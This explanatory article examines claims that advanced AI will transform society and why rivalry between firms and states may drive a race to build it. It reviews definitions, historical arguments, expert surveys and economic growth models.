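# Why advanced AI is expected to transform society, and how market competition and national defence drive the race to build it

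## What does it mean to say that AI will transform society and that this drives a race?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought only a mind could do, such as translating, recognising faces, writing software and, lately, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Many of the people who build, fund and govern AI now believe that more advanced systems will change society on the scale of the great economic upheavals of the past. Many also believe that this prospect has started a race, in which companies and governments develop the technology faster than they think safe because they fear that a rival will build more advanced AI first.

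The claim that AI will transform society implies a race to build it only with several further assumptions, though people usually state the two together, as if the race followed from the size of the change. Most of the key words in the argument also have more than one meaning.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI usually means AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaking organisation. Karnofsky chose those two revolutions because he could think of nothing more significant in history. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but said he had seen no data or argument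 that should make anyone confident about the date.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) reviewed the history of technology in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They judged that electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life greatly, but did not by themselves change the nature of civilisation as farming had, or raise measures of human well-being as sharply as industrialisation had. They also found that others used the word "transformative" much more loosely. One scholar's definition covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, and in 2018 the White House declared that AI was "quickly transforming American life". Two people who agree that AI will transform society may therefore expect changes of very different scale.

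Karnofsky knew that his definition left much to judgment, so he added a more detailed one. AI would count as transformative if it fitted any of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
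- It was itself the driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system could meet the description about jobs on the day its developers finished it, before any employer had bought it. Whether it meets the headline definition depends on what happens to the world afterwards. Karnofsky noted that neither version strictly implies the other.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The term describes only the machine's abilities, and definitions differ on how capable it must be. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term for AI with human-level cognitive abilities, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves it for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent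 humans. The second standard is far harder to meet, so two forecasters who disagree only about the definition can give very different dates for AGI.

AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up science dramatically, even if it did other tasks poorly. Conversely, an AGI might change little if it cost far more to run than the staff it could replace.

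Superintelligence is further off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Karnofsky quotes, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap between it and people might be as wide as the gap between people and frogs.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprints the order. Its definition clause, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, gives the new term exactly the scope that "artificial intelligence" already had in US law. That law covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people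 set.

### Capability and diffusion

Economists have an older term for technologies with wide effects, "general-purpose technologies". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take their definition from the economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors: such a technology starts with much room for improvement, eventually comes into wide use, has many uses, and produces many spillovers, or effects well beyond the people who make or buy it. Steam engines, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy, but they are not a general-purpose technology. A technology can therefore transform one domain while leaving the rest of the economy much the same.

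The word "eventually" in that definition reflects the difference between capability, which is what AI systems can do, and diffusion, which is how widely people use them. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. Diffusion often lags far behind capability in general-purpose technologies, because large productivity gains tend to come only after the early improvements have partly run their course and people have developed complementary inventions. Rendall and colleagues report that sceptics of rapid change make a similar argument, that even the most brilliant idea must still get through procurement and production before it is used in practice. For example, if an AI system designed a promising drug in an afternoon, people would still have to run the trials and build the factory.

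Test scores provide evidence about AI's capability and productivity statistics about its diffusion, so one can't replace the other. Most talk of an AI race is about capability, but a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would also need a great deal of diffusion.

### Three contests that people call a race

Companies compete for customers, investors and scarce engineers. A government can hold all the companies in its country to the same rules.

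States compete for technological leadership because they value the wealth and security it can bring, and no government stands above them. President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links American leadership in AI to national and economic security and to "dominance across many domains".

An arms race is narrower than either. Each side builds more or better weapons because the other does. Armies do compete over military uses of AI, but scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, according to Hatz's review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises a further objection from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, that military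 spending on AI is growing far more slowly than the abnormal rates seen in real arms races. He thinks the pattern looks more like a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make its neighbours less safe.

The contests overlap, and politicians have reasons to blur them. The December 2025 order, as published in the Federal Register, declares that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and concludes that its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It uses a contest between states as a reason to loosen the rules on a contest between firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that policymakers and industry leaders have increasingly used the arms-race picture this way since 2022, especially in the United States but also in China. The race may still be real, but official talk of one is weak evidence for it, because officials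 may talk of a race to justify policies they want.

### How rivals can end up where none of them wants to be

Two hardware shops stand on the same street. When both close on Sundays, each takes £1,000 a week, and each owner values the day off at £100, so the week is worth £1,100 to each of them. If only one shop opens on Sundays, it takes £200 of trade from the other. Its owner then has £1,200 but no day off, while the other owner has £800 and a day off, worth £900 in total. If both open, each shop takes £1,000 again, but neither owner gets a day off.

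Each owner does better by opening, whatever the other does (£1,200 against £1,100 if the rival closes, £1,000 against £900 if the rival opens). So both open, and both end up £100 worse off than if both had stayed shut. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party makes the best choice for itself but all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to AI, where racing may serve each participant's short-term interest and still leave humanity worse off. The harm would come from an accident or a loss of control, and much of it would fall on people who took no part in the race.

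A law against Sunday trading would solve the shopkeepers' problem, as long as customers could not drive to the next town instead. The example also depends on the owners wanting to close on Sundays. An owner who likes working on Sundays opens because it suits her, so she is not trapped.

### Good and Vinge

The idea that machine intelligence would remake society is older than any race to build it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention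 people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good expected the change to "transform society in an unimaginable way", according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the twentieth century ended, but no one did. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he doesn't mention a competitor there.

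Competition is central to the version by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought no one could prevent it, because "the competitive advantage – economic, military, even artistic – of every advance in automation" was so compelling that forbidding such things by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

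Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. He thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous design. This is already most of the modern argument, though Vinge offered it as an observation about human nature and gave no evidence for it.

Vinge's conclusion is also stronger than his reason supports. He held that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. But a ban gives "someone else" the advantage only if it does not reach everyone. If all governments were afraid and could check on one another, Vinge would have to say who was left, perhaps a secret programme or a government that signed the ban and cheated. Both are possible, but how likely they are depends on what inspectors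 can detect, which he does not discuss.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the modern form of the claim runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI will have very large effects.
2. Much of the gain goes to whoever leads.
3. The rivals know this.
4. None of them can be sure that the others will hold back.
5. So each advances, even where it judges the risk too high.

Any one of the five steps can be false even if the others are true. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, assuming the earlier ones are true, should think it only about 33% likely that all five are true.

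Expert surveys and the economics of growth bear on how large AI's effects will be. The effects will not be very large if AI capabilities stall, and slow enough adoption would at least delay very large effects for a long time.

Judging whether the leader takes much of the gain requires separate evidence on how long leads last, how fast followers copy, and who ends up with the profits. A large share for the leader is in some tension with the claim of large effects, because general-purpose technologies are important partly for their spillovers, which are gains the leader fails to keep. Good's intelligence explosion is the main reason to expect AI to be different, because it might turn a small lead into an unassailable one. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who think espionage would make any such advantage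 short-lived.

"Know" in step 3 is too strong, since belief is enough. A race can start over a prize that does not exist if the rivals think it does, and proof that a lead in AI is worth little could slow only those who heard and accepted it. The evidence of what rivals believe is what their leaders say and how they spend money. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though a slogan is weaker evidence than a budget. The rivals may also want different things from AI, in which case one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

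How confident a developer can be that others will hold back depends partly on whether it can verify what they are doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is not easy to count. That confidence also depends on the record of past agreements on dangerous technologies and on the law, which can bind companies within one country far more easily than it can bind countries.

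The conclusion that developers advance against their own judgment of the risk is the hardest part of the argument to observe. A company may move fast because it feels trapped by its rivals, because it thinks the danger is small, or because it wants the revenue so much that it would move just as fast without rivals. These motives look the same from outside. Formal models and experiments can show how the incentives would affect people who do fear the risk. Finding out whether real developers are in that position requires comparing what they say about the danger with what they do when a rival is close behind, and looking for cases in which a developer slowed down anyway.

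## How many experts and leaders agree that AI will transform society?

Most economists and AI specialists who answer surveys expect AI to keep improving quickly and to raise growth. The typical economist among them doesn't expect a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though many prominent economists have signed a statement that one could happen. The case for an AI race begins with the claim that advanced AI will have very large effects, and people who make that claim often add that nearly every expert agrees, which these surveys only partly support.

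### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers released "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and more than 200 people had signed, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported that the total was approaching 2,000 two days later. Signatories included Paul Krugman from the political left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right, and technologists such as Eric Schmidt.

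The signatories agree that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. An economist who puts the chance of such a transformation at one in ten could therefore sign without overstating their view. Axios similarly attributes the broad support to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague".

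Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, signed the statement that Korinek helped to organise, but the two have published very different productivity estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Acemoglu calculated that realistic near-term use of AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Korinek modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. These results don't contradict each other, because Acemoglu was estimating the effect of AI taking over the tasks it might soon be able to do, while Korinek was assuming machines that outperform the vast majority of workers. The statement they both signed doesn't set out a shared forecast.

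Published forecasts vary even more widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collected estimates, ranging from 0.1% to 30%, of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade.

### A survey that asked for numbers

Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

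Respondents first divided 100% between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress.** AI is a capable assistant. It reviews scientific literature as well as a good PhD student does, completes half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, its laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can.
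- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It cuts years of research to months or days, outdoes every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, while robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The researchers also told respondents to judge what AI could do, bearing in mind that regulation or social norms might delay its use, so the survey separates what AI can do from how widely people use it.

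On average, the economists assigned a probability of 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate progress and 14.0% to rapid progress. The combined 61.4% for moderate or rapid progress can overstate how much they expect from AI, because more than three-quarters of it is for moderate progress. The survey also had no option below "slow", so a respondent who expected AI to stall had to choose a scenario in which it already does half of all day-long freelance software jobs.

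The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, puts the combined chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 62% among AI experts, with similar figures for superforecasters (55%) and the public (59%).

The economic forecasts are much less dramatic. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year both from 2025 to 2029 and in the late 2040s. It had grown by about 2.4% a year over the previous five years. Respondents gave higher forecasts when asked what they would expect if rapid progress occurred. All the economic figures below are medians, and growth is the annual average for 2045–49.

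| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Expected growth | Growth if progress is rapid | Labour force participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
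| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

Raising growth from 2.5% to 3.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is about 62% in the United States today. Even under slow AI progress, the economists expected it to fall to 59.2%, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the further drop to 55% to AI and estimate it at about 10 million people. The richest tenth of US households hold about 71% of the wealth today.

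Each of these outcomes has a precedent. The US economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labour force participation was below 60% before women entered the workforce in large numbers, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. No group's median forecast came close to the growth of around 30% a year that some writers on AI discuss. The median economist's growth forecast therefore falls short of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense, even for a world where machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030.

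The median forecast also leaves out considerable uncertainty. If AI progress is rapid, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' individual forecasts for that case, about 14% of the probability fell on a labour-force participation rate below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce. Some of the respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful statistic, because the United States might no longer exist.

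### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham, later an organiser of the July statement, argued in 2025 that most disagreement over AI's economic effects is about how capable AI will become, rather than about economics. Two economists would disagree about AI if they both expected rapid progress to bring growth of 3.5%, but one thought such progress 5% likely and the other 50%. They would disagree about economics if they both thought rapid progress 14% likely, but one expected it to bring growth of 3% and the other 6%.

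Karger and colleagues tested his view by measuring where the spread in the forecasts comes from. For each economist they took three forecasts of growth (a central one, a low one and a high one) and fitted a probability distribution to them. They pooled the distributions and split the total variance, a standard measure of spread. For growth Y and scenario S, the split is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

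The first term is the average spread within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the average outcomes of different scenarios. Each term divides again into the uncertainty each economist reports and the differences between economists. The shares for growth from 2025 to 2029 are as follows.

| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
|---|---|---|
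| How the economy performs within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario occurs | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The economists' disagreement about how AI would affect growth therefore accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as their disagreement about how fast AI will improve. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effect accounts for 39.7% of the spread, and disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounts for 0.2%. In both cases, though, most of the spread comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecasts.

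A rough check of the raw answers gives a similar result. A quarter of the economists put the chance of rapid progress at 20% or more, and another quarter put it at 6.7% or less. The median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% would add only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Assuming rapid progress, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

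The method tilts the result somewhat towards disagreement about economics. The researchers had low and high forecasts only for rapid progress and for the future as a whole, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore appear to disagree about economics when they may disagree about AI. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a 60% chance or more, and another quarter gave it less than 17%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart, so a difference that wide would change an economist's overall forecast by about a quarter of a point, whereas the middle half of those overall forecasts spanned a full point.

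Karger and colleagues also admit that people may picture different machines when they read the label "rapid", although the written explanations suggest that most pictured similar ones. They say that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations of AI. Cunningham's claim about the gap between a typical economist and the head of an AI company could therefore be true alongside their findings about disagreement among economists.

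The economists gave mostly economic reasons for expecting so little: companies are slow to adopt new technology, the population is ageing, and power plants and data centres take years to build. These reasons are similar to the view that AI is a "normal technology", which the next section covers along with the growth models.

### Polls of other economists and of AI researchers

The Clark Center for Global Markets regularly polls two standing panels, one American and one European, with more than 80 economists in total. In 2025 it asked whether AI would bring "a substantial increase in the growth rates of real per capita income" in the United States and Western Europe over ten years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that 46% of the American panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with each answer weighted by the respondent's confidence. The Europeans answered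 similarly.

Hardly anyone on either panel thinks AI will do nothing for growth, but "substantial" can cover very different amounts. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a substantial effect as one large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". The Europeans' published comments give a better idea of the sizes they had in mind. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics called an extra 0.6 to 1.3 points of productivity growth significant. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute thought a gain of at least half a point was more likely than not. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD also expected higher growth, but "not that large". On the American panel, Ivan Werning of MIT commented that he was sure only that the overall effect would be positive.

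Economists can therefore agree that AI will raise growth, even substantially, while expecting an effect closer to that of the late-1990s computer boom than that of the industrial revolution. Karger and colleagues say the computer boom arguably added about 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and the economists they surveyed expected AI to add about half as much by 2030.

The American panel was less sure about jobs. In a May 2026 poll reported in the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026), only 9% agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years, while a quarter disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain. More of the panel, 51%, agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of many high-skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. The largest majority, 69%, agreed that AI would make the returns to education substantially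 more uncertain.

A smaller poll found a similar split. *We Must Act Now – Warning on AI*, a round-up of press coverage, describes a Wall Street Journal survey from about a month before the July statement, in which eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to leave the number of jobs unchanged, five expected a net loss and three expected a net gain.

Karger and colleagues report that in an older survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate among 2,778 AI researchers was that AI will outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, though individual answers differed greatly. This estimate is about what AI will be able to do, not how widely it will be used. It is compatible with the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress by 2030, because the rapid scenario requires AI to surpass people at most tasks, not all of them.

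Some economists expect AI to affect jobs and productivity but do not say when, which makes their predictions hard to check. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said that AI has not yet hit the labour market or radically changed corporate productivity, "but I think it's coming". *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, published in the Oman Observer, quotes him as part of a wider change of mood among economists.

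### Company heads and governments

The heads of AI companies expect AI to have larger effects than economists do. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while AI creates unprecedented wealth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Karger and colleagues quote both, along with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who says that AI "will eliminate jobs". In their survey, the median economist expected American unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. Even the median AI expert expected no more than 8% in 2050 after rapid progress. Amodei was describing a possibility, so these medians don't refute him, but the typical economist or AI expert surveyed expected unemployment to stay below his range.

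National leaders also use grand language, as President Trump's "Super Intelligence" order shows, but official growth forecasts are far more ordinary. Karger and colleagues compared nine public and private growth forecasts for 2025–29. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, below the 2.5% that the surveyed economists expected. The ninth, from the White House's budget office, was 2.8%, which may owe more to other policies than to AI. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress, projects that labour force participation in the late 2040s will be about the same as today.

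Most of these forecasts date from 2025, and official forecasters tend to be cautious. Still, governments use such forecasts to plan taxes and pensions, so a government that seriously expected AI to transform the economy would have good reason to revise them.

### Are the respondents a fair sample?

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They kept the 121 who met their criteria. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those invited. Only two were from the category of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers gave more weight to under-represented regions and experience levels, which made the growth forecasts slightly lower and the participation forecasts more extreme.

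Weights of this kind can't correct for interest in AI itself. An economist who will spend eight hours on a survey about AI probably takes the subject more seriously than one who declines. If so, the average economist is probably less excited about AI than the average respondent, and self-selection cannot easily explain why the growth forecasts are so modest. Self-selection is a much bigger problem for the July statement, since nobody knows how many economists read it and decided not to sign.

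This is less of a problem for the Clark Center's polls, because the same people answer questions on every subject. According to the Center's list, 41 of the 45 members of the American panel answered the question about unemployment. The eminent economists missing from Karger's sample are well represented on the panel, and their most common answer on both growth and unemployment was "uncertain".

### Does industry exaggerate?

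AI companies have an interest in large claims about AI, which help them attract investors and staff. Some of the July signatories had ties to these companies. They included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026) and executives from Google (KSAT, 2026), and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which funded the survey, also has its own views on AI, and Karnofsky wrote his definition of transformative AI for it.

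AI experts' 62% for moderate or rapid progress is only one point above the economists' figure. If self-interest were driving the experts' answers, they should differ more from those of people with nothing to sell. The experts do expect considerably more growth from rapid progress than economists do, 5.3% against 3.5%. But the public's 4.5% is also well above the economists' figure, and nearly half of the "AI experts" work at policy institutes rather than companies.

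The AI experts were also more pessimistic than the economists about workers. Under rapid progress, they expected labour's share of output to fall to 40% by 2050, while the economists expected 45%. Such a forecast seems unlikely to help sell AI, although a company can gain from appearing dangerously powerful. Self-interest may well explain the boldest claims of company heads, but it can't explain why economists and superforecasters, few of whom have AI to sell, also expect large advances.

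### Are forecasters too slow?

Experts have recently underestimated how fast AI systems improve on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to test them, so AI forecasts are often criticised for lagging behind the technology. There is some sign that opinion has been catching up. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month over three years. In February 2026 its members considered the same scenarios as Karger's respondents and gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

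This is what one would expect if the economists' caution is mostly about the economy. If all 69 of them became certain of rapid progress, then by their own numbers the median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise from 2.5% to about 3.5%, which would be a boom but hardly an industrial revolution. A poor record on benchmarks casts doubt on the 14% figure, but much less on the 3.5% growth forecast.

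The 3.5% forecast could be wrong for other reasons. Nobody has seen an economy in which machines surpass people at most tasks, so nobody has a track record of forecasting one. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents stayed too close to the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. Forecasters who start from a chart of steady 2% growth may hesitate to predict 10%, even after reading about what robots could do.

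### Would it be a good thing?

The economist John Cochrane, a sharp critic of the July statement, accepts that AI might have big effects and could have risks. But he rejects the call for policymakers to steer it "before they have any idea what they're doing", and Axios reports that he is glad nobody steered the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that the industry's pursuit of AGI is already "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and needs redirecting. The two could want opposite policies even if they agreed on every forecast in this section.

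The economists in Karger's survey expected that, with rapid AI progress, the median American household would earn $100,000 a year by 2050 after inflation, about $7,000 more than in their overall forecast. But they also expected average life satisfaction to be slightly lower, at 6.5 instead of 6.7 on a ten-point scale.

The public wants more protection than economists do. In Karger's survey, 57.1% of the public respondents and 13.7% of the economists supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, while 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of the economists supported a universal basic income. The 401 public respondents came from an online recruitment service and were not weighted to match the population, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) similarly report in *Milken-Harris Poll* that 80% of Americans want AI workforce programmes now.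 But people can want such programmes while expecting only moderate change, just as they buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. In Karger's survey, the public forecast growth of 2.4% a year up to 2030, almost the same as the economists did, but were about four times as likely to support the job guarantee.

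## Why do economists disagree about how large the change will be?

Acemoglu's and Korinek's estimates of productivity growth differ by a factor of more than 250. Both estimates follow in a few steps from assumptions about which tasks AI takes over, whether research is one of them, and how much the economy still depends on the tasks left to people. Anyone who doubts one of these assumptions can change it and calculate a new forecast.

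### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which first circulated in 2024, Acemoglu starts from Hulten's theorem. If a new tool makes one part of the economy cheaper to run, total productivity rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage saved. For example, if bakeries make up 1% of the economy and a better oven cuts their costs by 10%, the whole economy becomes 0.1% more productive.

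For AI, the sum needs the share of GDP in the tasks that AI will affect and the average saving on them. Acemoglu took one estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, and another that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years. Multiplying them gives 4.6% of GDP. Experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of such tasks by about 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. The productivity gain over ten years is therefore

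4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%.

Larger inputs give larger results:

| Share of GDP in affected tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28 |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.58 |
| 40% | 30% | 12% | 1.1 |

The top row uses Acemoglu's own inputs. In the second row, firms use AI for everything it could help with, instead of 23% of it. The last two rows are illustrations in which AI also saves more on each task or reaches more of the economy. A gain of about 0.6 points a year would be close to what computers added in the late 1990s.

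Other economists have made similar changes. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, ten times his figure. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, allowed for the drag from industries that use little AI and got between 0.25 and 0.6 points. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to a wider range of occupations, but projects a gain of only 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The gain grows little after 2035 because a cheaper method raises productivity only once, when firms adopt it.

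Progress in AI has made at least two of Acemoglu's inputs outdated. The 20% came from ratings of what GPT-4-generation language models could help with, and the 27% came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers' questions. Current systems can carry out long software tasks with little supervision, so AI can now do more tasks and save far more on some of them. The 23% is harder to judge. It came from a study of the cost of computer vision systems, and it's probably too low for general-purpose models that a firm can rent by the hour. But it also stands in for how quickly firms adopt AI, which doesn't depend only on how good the models are.

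This formula can't produce explosive growth, whatever the inputs. A cost saving can't exceed 100%, so even if AI did the affected tasks for free, productivity would rise by roughly their share of GDP and then level off. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ones, above all research and development. It argues that even a mild change, such as more fields making advances with deep learning, could double the rate of productivity growth.

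### What happens if AI does research?

Economists generally hold that long-run growth comes from new ideas, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Until now ideas have come from people, and a country doesn't get more people just by getting richer. If AI could do research, a richer economy could add researchers by buying computers. The extra research would produce new ideas that raise output, and the higher output would pay for still more research.

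Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth could explode if AI fully automated both research and the production of goods. Automating production matters because it removes the shortage of workers. Suppose each £1 of machinery yields 40p of output a year, a fifth of output goes into new machinery, and 5% of the machinery wears out. The stock of machinery then grows by 8% − 5% = 3% a year. If the machines needed people to operate them, a country that built them much faster would soon run out of operators. With full automation, output grows as fast as the stock of machinery. If new ideas then make every machine twice as productive, growth rises to 16% − 5% = 11% a year. Another doubling takes it to 27%.

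Philip Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of this kind and found that some lead to hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. At 2% growth, a doubling takes about 35 years. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, the economy would double infinitely many times within about 70 years. That can't happen, so the models in effect predict that growth would keep accelerating until it hit a limit they leave out, such as land or energy.

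The feedback can also die out, because new ideas become harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that after the stock of ideas doubles, research must be eight times as large to keep ideas growing at the same rate. Growth therefore explodes only if a doubling of ideas eventually makes the economy more than eight times as large, so that it can fund more than the required research. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, the economy eventually becomes about seven times as large if machines improve at the pace seen across American private business since 1950, and about seventy times as large if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Small differences in how fast machines improve can therefore determine whether growth explodes or settles down.

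Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, define explosive growth as growth about ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies. At 30% a year, for example, an economy doubles in under three years. They examined a dozen arguments on both sides and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They complain that many objections lack numbers. For example, they think anyone who argues that physical limits will slow the economy should say whether that would happen at 3% growth or at 300%. But they also warn against placing much confidence in their own estimate, because it applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

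### The bottleneck reply

Suppose a commuter spends half an hour on a train and then half an hour walking. Even a train that took no time would only halve the journey. Jones and Tonetti think economies work in a similar way, and they call the slow tasks "weak links".

How much the weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. It's zero if tasks must combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a cake. Take two equally important sets of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If the economy produces A of the first set and B of the second, total output is

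Y = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B).

Both start at 1, so total output is also 1. Now let AI improve the first set while the second stays the same:

| Output of the first set (A) | Total output (Y) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
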